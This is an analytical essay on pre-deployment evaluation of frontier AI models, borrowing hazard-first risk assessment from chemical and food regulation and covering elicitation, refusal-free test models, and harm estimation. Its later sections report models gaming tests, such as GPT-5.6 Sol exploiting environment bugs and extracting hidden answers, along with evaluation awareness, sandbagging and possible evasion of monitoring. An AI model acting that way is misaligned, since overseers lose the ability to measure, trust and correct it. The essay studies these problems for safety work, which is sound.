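# Measuring the hazard before choosing safeguards in pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI models

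## Hazards, risks and the order of a risk assessment

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, much of this testing checks whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen, or whether it might take damaging actions that nobody asked for. Developers also build safeguards against such harm, and they have to decide whether to measure the hazard or choose the safeguards first.

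Suppose a company has just trained a model that writes software much better than its predecessor did. The safety team has six weeks until the planned release and cannot test everything. It seems sensible to measure the model's capabilities before spending that time on a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious code. The team does not yet know whether the model can find new flaws in well-defended systems or only repeat textbook attacks, and a filter good enough for textbook attacks may be inadequate for new ones. The team also does not know whether the model's biology capabilities have improved, which would create a risk the filter does not address. However, the company's own engineers started using the model yesterday, and six weeks may not be enough to measure what it can do.

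Chemical and food regulators faced this kind of problem long before AI developers did, and they settled on a set of terms and an order for the steps of a risk assessment.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. A risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm, given who is exposed to the hazard and which protections are in place. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards under two United Nations agencies, makes the same distinction for food in its *Procedural Manual* (2014). It defines a hazard as any biological, chemical or physical agent in food that could damage health, and risk as a function of the probability and severity of that damage.

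Benzene is a solvent that causes leukaemia. A litre of it in a sealed steel drum in a locked store harms nobody. If the same litre is in an open tray in a workshop, the people there breathe the vapour all day. The hazard is the same in both places, because the benzene has the same effect on bone marrow. The exposure, meaning the contact between the hazard and the people it can harm, is greater in the workshop, and so the risk is greater too. The drum is a safeguard, which is any measure that lowers the risk. Some risk, called the residual risk, remains with the safeguard in place, because drums corrode and somebody will eventually have to open this one to use the benzene.

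Evaluators can't determine how strong a model's safeguards need to be without knowing what harm the model could do without them, just as choosing a container for a chemical requires knowing how dangerous the chemical is. A clean safety record doesn't provide this information. A mild substance left in the open and a lethal one sealed in steel may both have injured no one. Similarly, a model that has done no damage with its filters in place may be harmless, or the filters may have prevented the damage.

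### The sequence for chemicals and food

The classical order of a risk assessment comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after disputed decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, in which critics attacked the agencies' procedures as well as their conclusions. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) credits the Red Book with being the first to codify the method. The method has four steps, followed by a decision.

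A risk assessment begins with hazard identification, in which assessors determine whether an agent can cause a particular health effect. The answer is yes or no in theory, but few chemicals have conclusive human data, so assessors fall back on experiments with rats and mice, quick laboratory tests for mutations, and the agent's structural resemblance to known carcinogens. Waiting for human evidence would defeat the purpose because, as the National Research Council pointed out, nobody wants to release a new substance and learn years later that it was a powerful carcinogen.

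The next step is dose-response assessment, which estimates how the frequency of the effect rises with the dose. The Red Book describes tests in which laboratories give one group of animals the highest dose it can tolerate, give a second group half that dose, and leave a third group undosed. High doses make the test less likely to miss a real carcinogen. But people are usually exposed to far lower doses, so assessors have to extend a curve down to those doses from one or two data points. The largest study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. Agencies often cared about risks as small as 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower.

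The gap matters because the data do not determine the curve. The National Research Council plotted five mathematical models against a single mouse experiment. All five could fit the observations about equally well, but they diverged below the tested doses, where regulators needed an answer. The 24,000-animal study seemed to show a threshold below which one bladder carcinogen had no effect, but when analysts replotted the data at finer resolution, tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses. For ozone and carbon monoxide, EPA, the US environmental regulator, can avoid this problem by using human data at the levels people breathe, but it can seldom do so for toxic air pollutants.

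Exposure assessment measures or estimates who is exposed to an agent, and how intensely, how often and for how long. For a chemical not yet on the market, the exposures are hypothetical. Assessors can estimate exposure without controls, as from an open tray, or with them, as from a sealed drum.

In risk characterisation, assessors combine exposure with dose-response to estimate how much harm will occur, and they carry forward the doubts from every earlier step. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let the curve give a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer at a certain dose, and let two million people receive that dose:

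2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20 expected cases.

Suppose the factory now fits a filter that cuts everyone's dose to a tenth. If the curve is a straight line through zero, 2 expected cases remain. If the curve has a threshold above the new dose, none remain, and if risk falls by a smaller proportion than dose, more than 2 may remain. The number of cases the same filter prevents therefore depends on the shape of the curve, which is the best reason in the chemical example for studying the hazard before paying for the filter.

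In the last step, risk management, an agency weighs the assessment together with costs, engineering and politics, and chooses what to do. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's working principles, its committees should have the conclusion of the risk assessment before they make final proposals or decisions. People disagree about how sharply to separate the assessors from the managers.

The Commission uses the same four steps but calls the second one hazard characterisation and defines it more loosely. Assessors should establish a dose-response relation for a chemical, but for a biological or physical hazard they should do so only if they can obtain the data. Otherwise they may describe the harm in words.

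The Red Book also does not require every assessment to run to the end. An assessment may stop after hazard identification, either because assessors found no adverse effect or because an agency decides, for policy or legal reasons, to act without further analysis. The classical method therefore let managers choose to act against a hazard before anyone had finished measuring it. Similarly, the Codex Alimentarius Commission has assessors report their uncertainty and lets managers decide what to do about it.

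### The ISO order

Organisations outside chemistry and food often follow ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) begins with scope, context and criteria. Risk assessment comes next and consists of risk identification, risk analysis and risk evaluation, in that order. The last step is risk treatment, which means selecting and carrying out measures. The standard is guidance, and ISO notes that organisations cannot use it for certification.

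Both orders put the choice of safeguards after assessment, but they differ in where they place the judgement of whether a risk is acceptable. The Red Book assigns it to risk management, because it depends on values. ISO includes it in assessment, as a step called evaluation, in which the organisation compares the risk it has analysed with criteria it set at the start. ISO's arrangement is attractive for AI, where company frameworks and some laws now set criteria in advance. A developer that has written down what it will not accept finds it harder to loosen those limits after seeing the results. The term is confusing, though, because in AI an "evaluation" usually means a test of a model, which in ISO's scheme would count as identification or analysis.

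*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies the ISO order to frontier AI, with a reservation about how ISO 31000 defines risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so an opportunity can count as a risk. For its content, the paper gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. This definition is close to the Codex one and is the one that matters for dangerous capabilities.

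### From a chemical to a model

When this sequence is applied to a frontier model, the developer asks what the model can do, how far harm from it could reach, and how both change as training continues, and then chooses safeguards. The hazard is a capability, such as skill at finding software flaws, or a tendency, such as a habit of exceeding its instructions. Hazard characterisation here covers all three questions, so it is much broader than the Codex step of the same name.

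Evaluators measure a model's hazard best when they test it hard and with its safeguards off. Toxicologists use high doses for much the same reason, since a weak test misses real hazards. Some scientists objected that a massive dose may overwhelm the body's normal defences and produce effects that nobody would suffer at ordinary exposures. One can object similarly to testing a model without its safeguards. The reply in both cases is that the test shows what the substance or model can do, and someone still has to estimate the exposure.

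The second question covers who could use the capability, against whom, and how much damage they could do. Toxicologists divide these issues between dose-response and exposure.

The third question has no real counterpart in the Red Book, because benzene stays the same from month to month and a model changes as it is trained. Pre-training is the first long stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the result into a useful assistant or agent. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, is a method in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Internal deployment is the use of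 a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often well before any release.

These stages differ from the chemical case in two ways. First, exposure can begin with internal deployment, before the public has heard of the model, so tests that finish before the release may still finish after exposure has begun. Second, developers apply some safeguards by changing the model itself. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model during post-training to turn down harmful requests, whereas storing benzene in a drum leaves the benzene unchanged. Evaluators who want to test a model without refusal training may therefore need a different checkpoint from the one the company plans to sell.

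Conventional risk assessment is also hard to apply to general-purpose models because assessors normally start from what a product is for. A pesticide is labelled for use on a particular crop in a particular season, while a general-purpose model can be put to any use its users think of. Ziosi and colleagues observe that risk managers must therefore consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that their methods for doing so remain immature. What a frontier system can do depends on the context, the prompt, and the tools and other software connected to it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not go through the possible misuses systematically. Most existing AI standards do not address this problem, since their drafters had narrow, single-purpose systems in mind.

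AI evaluation also has no agreed measure of dose. One could measure queries, users, hours of computing time or the skill of the person asking, but no accepted curve relates any of these to harm in the way that one relates milligrams of a chemical to tumours. The method can still be used, because food safety already applies it to biological hazards that have no such curve, but calculations like the one with the 20 cases are not possible. Any "level" of dangerous capability is also a threshold that somebody chose, and the vanishing threshold in the bladder-cancer data shows that a threshold can look firmer than it is.

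Adversaries are probably the most serious difficulty. Workers in the workshop don't try to increase their exposure to benzene, but someone who wants malicious code from a model will rephrase a refused request, break it into innocent-looking pieces, or try to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The probability of harm then depends on how strong the safeguards are and how badly somebody wants to get past them. Assessors can't estimate it as a steady frequency in a population, and they can learn little about either factor from data on ordinary users. If the hazard is a tendency of the model, the model itself may work around the safeguards.

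### A loop, not a single pass

Most standards treat this sequence as a loop. The Codex Alimentarius Commission calls risk analysis iterative and expects managers to review their decisions as new data arrive. Managers may also go back to the assessors to ask how the risk would change under each option. ISO places monitoring and review after treatment. The National Research Council carefully distinguished assessment from management but wanted communication between them in both directions.

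In outline, a model's developer measures the hazard, chooses safeguards, and then tests again with the safeguards on to estimate the residual risk. If the residual risk is too high, the developer strengthens the safeguards or holds the model back. When a new checkpoint has new capabilities, the developer starts again by measuring the hazard.

On this reading, a developer can measure the hazard first and still protect the model with temporary safeguards during testing. The Codex rule requires only that the assessment come before final decisions. For a frontier model, publishing the weights is the clearest case of a final decision, because the developer cannot recall the copies, whatever later tests find.

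## Measuring what a model can do without its safeguards

Thorough tests take weeks and need specialists, so developers usually run quick automated tests first and save the thorough ones for models they can't clear with the quick ones. Someone then has to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level set in advance that triggers required safeguards. Evaluators rule out a threshold when they can show, with stated confidence, that the model is below it. Most of the difficulties come from having to prove that a model can't do something.

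### From screening to a judgement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members assess a new model, starting by comparing it with an older one they have already judged safe to release. The comparison takes a few days and uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model already on sale without biology safeguards, the evaluators can usually stop there. If it does better, they consider how close it might be to the threshold, because a small gain may matter just below the threshold but not far below it. Developers may test a model further when they are in doubt, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

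Benchmarks are a weak basis for anything beyond screening. The usual cybersecurity benchmark, for example, consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover a hidden string of text. These leave out much of what a real attacker has to do. Even so, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards it examined.

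The next tests target bottlenecks, the steps that stop most people who attempt an attack. Evaluators write down a threat model, which is a path from a capability, through an actor and a series of steps, to a harm. They then ask experts which steps are bottlenecks. If the experts name laboratory skill, the evaluators might test whether the model can work out why a virology experiment failed, and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. Specialists also red-team the model, playing the part of an attacker to try to get dangerous help from it. For a model near a threshold, this stage takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up. If the model gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer can add precautionary safeguards or simulate a large part of the attack, for example in an uplift trial, which compares people working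 with the model to people working without it.

Experts can misidentify the bottleneck. A model that is poor at inventing new pathogens may still help someone in a way nobody tested, and two models that each fail at a different step could succeed together. In practice, developers also often repeat these stages or run them in parallel.

Evaluators need a level to compare the results with. The Frontier Model Forum suggests expert performance as one such level. If a novice using the model still does far worse than a PhD virologist on the key tasks, the model has probably not removed the bottleneck. This assumes that people well below expert level cannot do unacceptable harm. When there is little direct evidence, domain experts decide, and they leave a safety margin by setting the alert level below the level they think is dangerous.

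In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any such judgement what the evaluators measured and which claims the measurement supports. The second question is hard to answer for Anthropic's autumn 2026 biology results on Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams of experts worked with the model on scenarios, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but they estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card and agrees with the decision, but asks which higher number would have changed it. Anthropic also reported that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on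 existing work, which supports the decision but does not establish what result from the next model would be too high.

### Testing a model that does not refuse

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation groups evaluations by purpose. Maximal capability evaluations are meant to find the most a model can do before its developer adds safeguards, safeguard evaluations test the model with those safeguards in place, and uplift studies measure the model's effect on human users.

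Evaluators need to test models without safeguards because a refusal and a failure can produce the same score. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss model on long written questions about creating a biological threat. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its ability in biology. A version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to comply, and to do better at biology, beat an approximate expert baseline of 20%.

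A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model with its safeguards absent or switched off. The Frontier Model Forum says the best time to run one is after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds safeguards. However, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that such a model may never have existed, because developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. In that case, the developer has to make a "helpful-only" version for the test, which complies with every request it can fulfil.

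Almost no users will have access to a model without its safeguards, but attackers can come close by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that work around a model's refusals, or by retraining the model through the developer's fine-tuning service. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to test against a particular attacker, such as someone who has stolen the weights but lacks the computing power to retrain them much, instead of assuming unlimited resources.

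A helpful-only version is also dangerous to keep on a company's servers. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend strict security and restricted access. Those measures seem adequate for a small internal team, but they become harder to maintain as more outside evaluators need access.

### Prompts, tools, computing power and fine-tuning

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that evaluators use to draw out the most a model can do. Each can change the result, even for a model that never refuses.

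A prompt that includes worked examples, or asks for step-by-step reasoning, can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends wording the same request in several ways, so that a low score does not reflect one poor wording. Evaluators can also give the model tools, such as a browser to look up a laboratory protocol or a terminal to run code and see the results. They can put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that tracks its progress and splits long jobs into parts. They can also use more computing power for longer reasoning or more attempts at each task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can add skill as well as remove refusals.

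An evaluator could keep trying to draw out a model's capabilities indefinitely. The Forum proposes matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically put in. Outsiders also keep finding better methods in the months after a release, so evaluators can leave a margin for future techniques or set an expiry date for the result.

The Frontier Model Forum describes these tests as establishing a model's upper bound, whereas Bowen and colleagues treat the results as lower bounds. Bowen and colleagues are right about the results. Evaluators try to find the most a model can do, but their best score shows only that it can do at least that much.

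### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. The models in the pre-release study are now old and the findings are dated, but the study's design is still a good example of serious elicitation.

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement-learning infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, as that attacker might. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had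 inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a separate set of professional-level challenges for testing.

They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could find elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

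Fine-tuning improved the biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser better. But the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

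In cybersecurity, fine-tuning changed very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

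Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But a determined attacker might have got more out of the model than they did, because they used basic scaffolds and a small training set with no real undiscovered software flaws. They also did not undo every safeguard. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of the pre-training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, and fine-tuning does not put that text back. A comparison with o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without the halving, suggested that the halving made little difference.

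For a single release, the comparison with existing models worries me less than any other part of the argument, but for a series of releases it worries me most.

A series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring freely available models past the High threshold without any one release standing out. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should consider absolute risk as well.

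### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers should publish results from before and after adding safeguards. Their argument starts from four possible combinations of these results.

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find no dangerous capability | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
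| Tests find a dangerous capability | May be safe behind a controlled interface, with the weights well protected | Unsafe to release in any form until safeguards improve |

A developer with only one kind of result cannot tell which cell its model belongs in, or how much to spend on security.

To illustrate this, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, chosen to be too mild to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as more openly dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and the other three models with 10–15%. With limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o exceeds both and falls in the worst cell, while o1 exceeds only the accuracy limit and could be safe behind an interface.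 *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes these limits as arbitrary. If the accuracy limit rises to 80%, all four models count as lacking dangerous capabilities. The example shows how to use the table, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous these models were.

Company disclosures in early 2025 had large gaps. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but had not said how often they refused, and had not reported results with safeguards on. Google's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. Meta gave one sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1, and some models that it tested "without guardrails" on cybersecurity still refused requests. Alibaba published a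 brief test of refusals, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly worked with the safeguarded versions. Access has since improved in at least one case. In 2026, OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Critics can reply that one convincing argument is enough, because the refusal rate does not matter to the release decision if a model cannot do anything dangerous. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal rate still helps a developer prepare for more capable models. This is a good reason to measure it, though it does not show that the release would be unsafe. The objection is weaker when a developer relies on refusals alone, because the developer does not know how much harm the model could do if somebody defeats them.

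Tests of safeguarded models have their own problems. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published on 13 November, covers a model's propensity to cause harm and explicitly sets aside measuring specific capabilities. Anthropic warns that refusal rates and single prompts can mislead, because users often extract harmful information gradually. According to the newspaper Business Standard, the company recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model for any inappropriate response. It also warns that test questions can leak into training data, which can spoil a capability test just as easily.

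### What it takes to rule a capability out

Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a test system 50 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 5.8%.

If a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is approximately 3/*n*, or 6% for 50 attempts. The evaluators can therefore say that the model probably succeeds less than 6% of the time, but not that it never succeeds.

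Now suppose that the true rate is 0.1%. Fifty trials will then find nothing about 95% of the time. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a good chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

The table shows how many failures evaluators would need to see, without a single success, to set tighter limits.

| Failures with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that limit |
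|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | about 1% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 63% |
| 60,000 | about 0.005% | about 5% |

Evaluators can rule out only success rates above some level, and the level that matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional capture-the-flag set. They thought this feasible for a well-resourced group privately searching open-source code for flaws. Hundreds of failed attempts would be much riskier for an attacker on a live network, who has to stay unnoticed.

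Sixty thousand trials of a long task would be too expensive, but evaluators can partly get around this by testing for something easier than full success. They can break a task into component skills, or give partial credit, so that progress shows before the model completes the whole task. They can also set a low bar for passing. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* quotes an earlier Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in 10 tries, because developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher. Even under this rule, a model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 35% chance of failing all 10 tries.

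The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent. Five attempts at each of 10 tasks provide less information than 50 independent trials would, because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason. The 6% limit also applies only to the prompts and tools that the evaluators used. If a better scaffold would raise the success rate to 30%, repeating the test with the old scaffold will not reveal that.

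### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Allowing several attempts is closer to real use, where people can often pick the best of several outputs. According to the same critique, companies mostly don't disclose their elicitation methods, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a weak test.

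Bowen and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by saying that policymakers should treat scores as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. The Frontier Model Forum adds that assessors should work closely with the company's post-training teams, who know best how to get good results from the model. Both suggestions help, but a margin protects people only if it is larger than the error. It may need to be large, since DeepMind's score changed almost fivefold.

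Security precautions can also limit elicitation. A model without its usual safeguards may probe beyond its test environment. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This precaution is reasonable, but the browser accounted for part of the biology improvement in gpt-oss, so an offline test may understate what an attacker with an internet connection could achieve.

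A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. It can then show that a model is strong but not that it is below a threshold, because a model with a perfect score could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. The simulated networks in the gpt-oss study had the opposite problem. Every model scored zero without hints, so the test could not distinguish between them. Developers respond to saturation by writing harder tasks, which take longer to build and run, and evaluators may have few of them when a new model arrives.

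### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

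The estimated time horizon depends on how METR (2026) treats these attempts. METR normally counts them as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If METR discards them, it loses all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

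None of these treatments is clearly correct. Counting a stolen answer as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had also relied partly on a comparison with a previous model, but it had a usable measurement too, a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes). The judgement on Sol may well be right, but it rests on the sort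 of comparison evaluators normally use for screening, and a comparison with the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from that trend.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

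Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for it with tools that read a model's internal activity, and scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in behavioural audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The audits examine behaviour, so these figures do not show that the models' capability scores are wrong. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about whether the awareness makes behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

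OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a recent study in which models with high rates of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, even though one would expect models to behave better under observation. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking them. A ranking is less useful for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, because evaluators need to know its actual level.

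Anthropic responds by making tests more realistic, for example by building them from real internal transcripts, and by not relying on any single line of evidence. It concedes that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

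The greater worry for capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers models that sandbag because a person instructed them to, and models that do it on their own, perhaps to improve their chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. Either kind of sandbagging would make a dangerous model look weak, and repeating the test would not help, since the model could underperform every time.

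Evaluators look for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The Frontier Model Forum treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible reason for further testing. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Such a check can miss a model that never mentions its intention to sandbag. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever saying so in its visible reasoning, but thezvi doubts that this will hold for more capable models. Fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss should in principle be a stronger check, because it directly rewards the model for succeeding at the task.

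METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to hide intentions, and its monitoring had caught the incidents. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, since training might have taught it to evade detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether such a model misbehaves less or has learned to hide it, because the evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

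## Estimating how far the harm could reach

A capability score describes what a model can do in a test, but a developer also has to estimate how much damage that capability could lead to. Many developers skip this step and simply apply the safeguards they have listed for a threshold when a model reaches it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer who has not measured the risk cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce it, or whether they reduce it enough. Measuring the risk requires working out who would use the capability, what else would have to go right for them, and how much harm they would then do.

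### Building a threat model

Ransomware is a convenient example because it is common and most of its damage is financial. Criminals break into a company's network, lock its files and demand money to unlock them. A threat model for this attack starts with the actor and their resources, say a gang of five people with some programming skill and a few thousand dollars. It then lists the attack's stages. Murray and colleagues take their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, but four simplified stages are enough here.

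For each of the four stages, evaluators estimate the gang's chance of success, assuming it has completed the earlier ones. The gang must complete all four, so its overall chance of success is the product of these estimates. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 50% | 50% |
| Reach the important machines | 4% | 20% |
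| Lock the files before anyone intervenes | 50% | 50% |
| Get paid | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The gang most often fails at reaching the important machines, where 24 out of 25 attempts fail. The model in the table makes success at this stage five times as likely, which raises the overall chance fivefold. A model that made the first stage certain would only double the overall chance, to 1%. A high score for writing deceptive emails, which mostly help with getting in, would therefore be weak evidence of danger from this gang.

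The stage that most limits the gang can also change. If a later model made success at the second stage certain, the overall chance of success would be 12.5%, and the other three stages would limit the gang equally.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a similar case in biology for analysing the whole chain, from developing a harmful substance to using it. It also concluded that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological risk. That conclusion is nearly two years old and concerns much weaker models than today's, but the advice to analyse the whole chain is still good.

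### The harm formula

The last part of the threat model is the damage if every stage succeeds. Evaluators can then combine everything:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose gangs like this one make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $2 million. These numbers are invented too.

Without the model: 1,000 × 0.5% × $2 million = $10 million a year.

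With the model: 1,000 × 2.5% × $2 million = $50 million a year.

The model adds $40 million a year in expected harm. But a crime that works more often may attract more criminals. If attempts also double, expected harm with the model is $100 million a year, and the model adds $90 million.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a version of this formula in which success depends on how long an attacker keeps working:

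expected harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Safeguards enter the formula as extra time. If attackers have to spend three hours getting around refusals for every hour of useful help, more of them will give up before they succeed.

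This calculation requires the success curve for the model without safeguards, which is a practical reason to measure the hazard first. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, such as that the number of attempts is fixed and that each attempt is independent of the others. They say a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

### How uncertainty compounds

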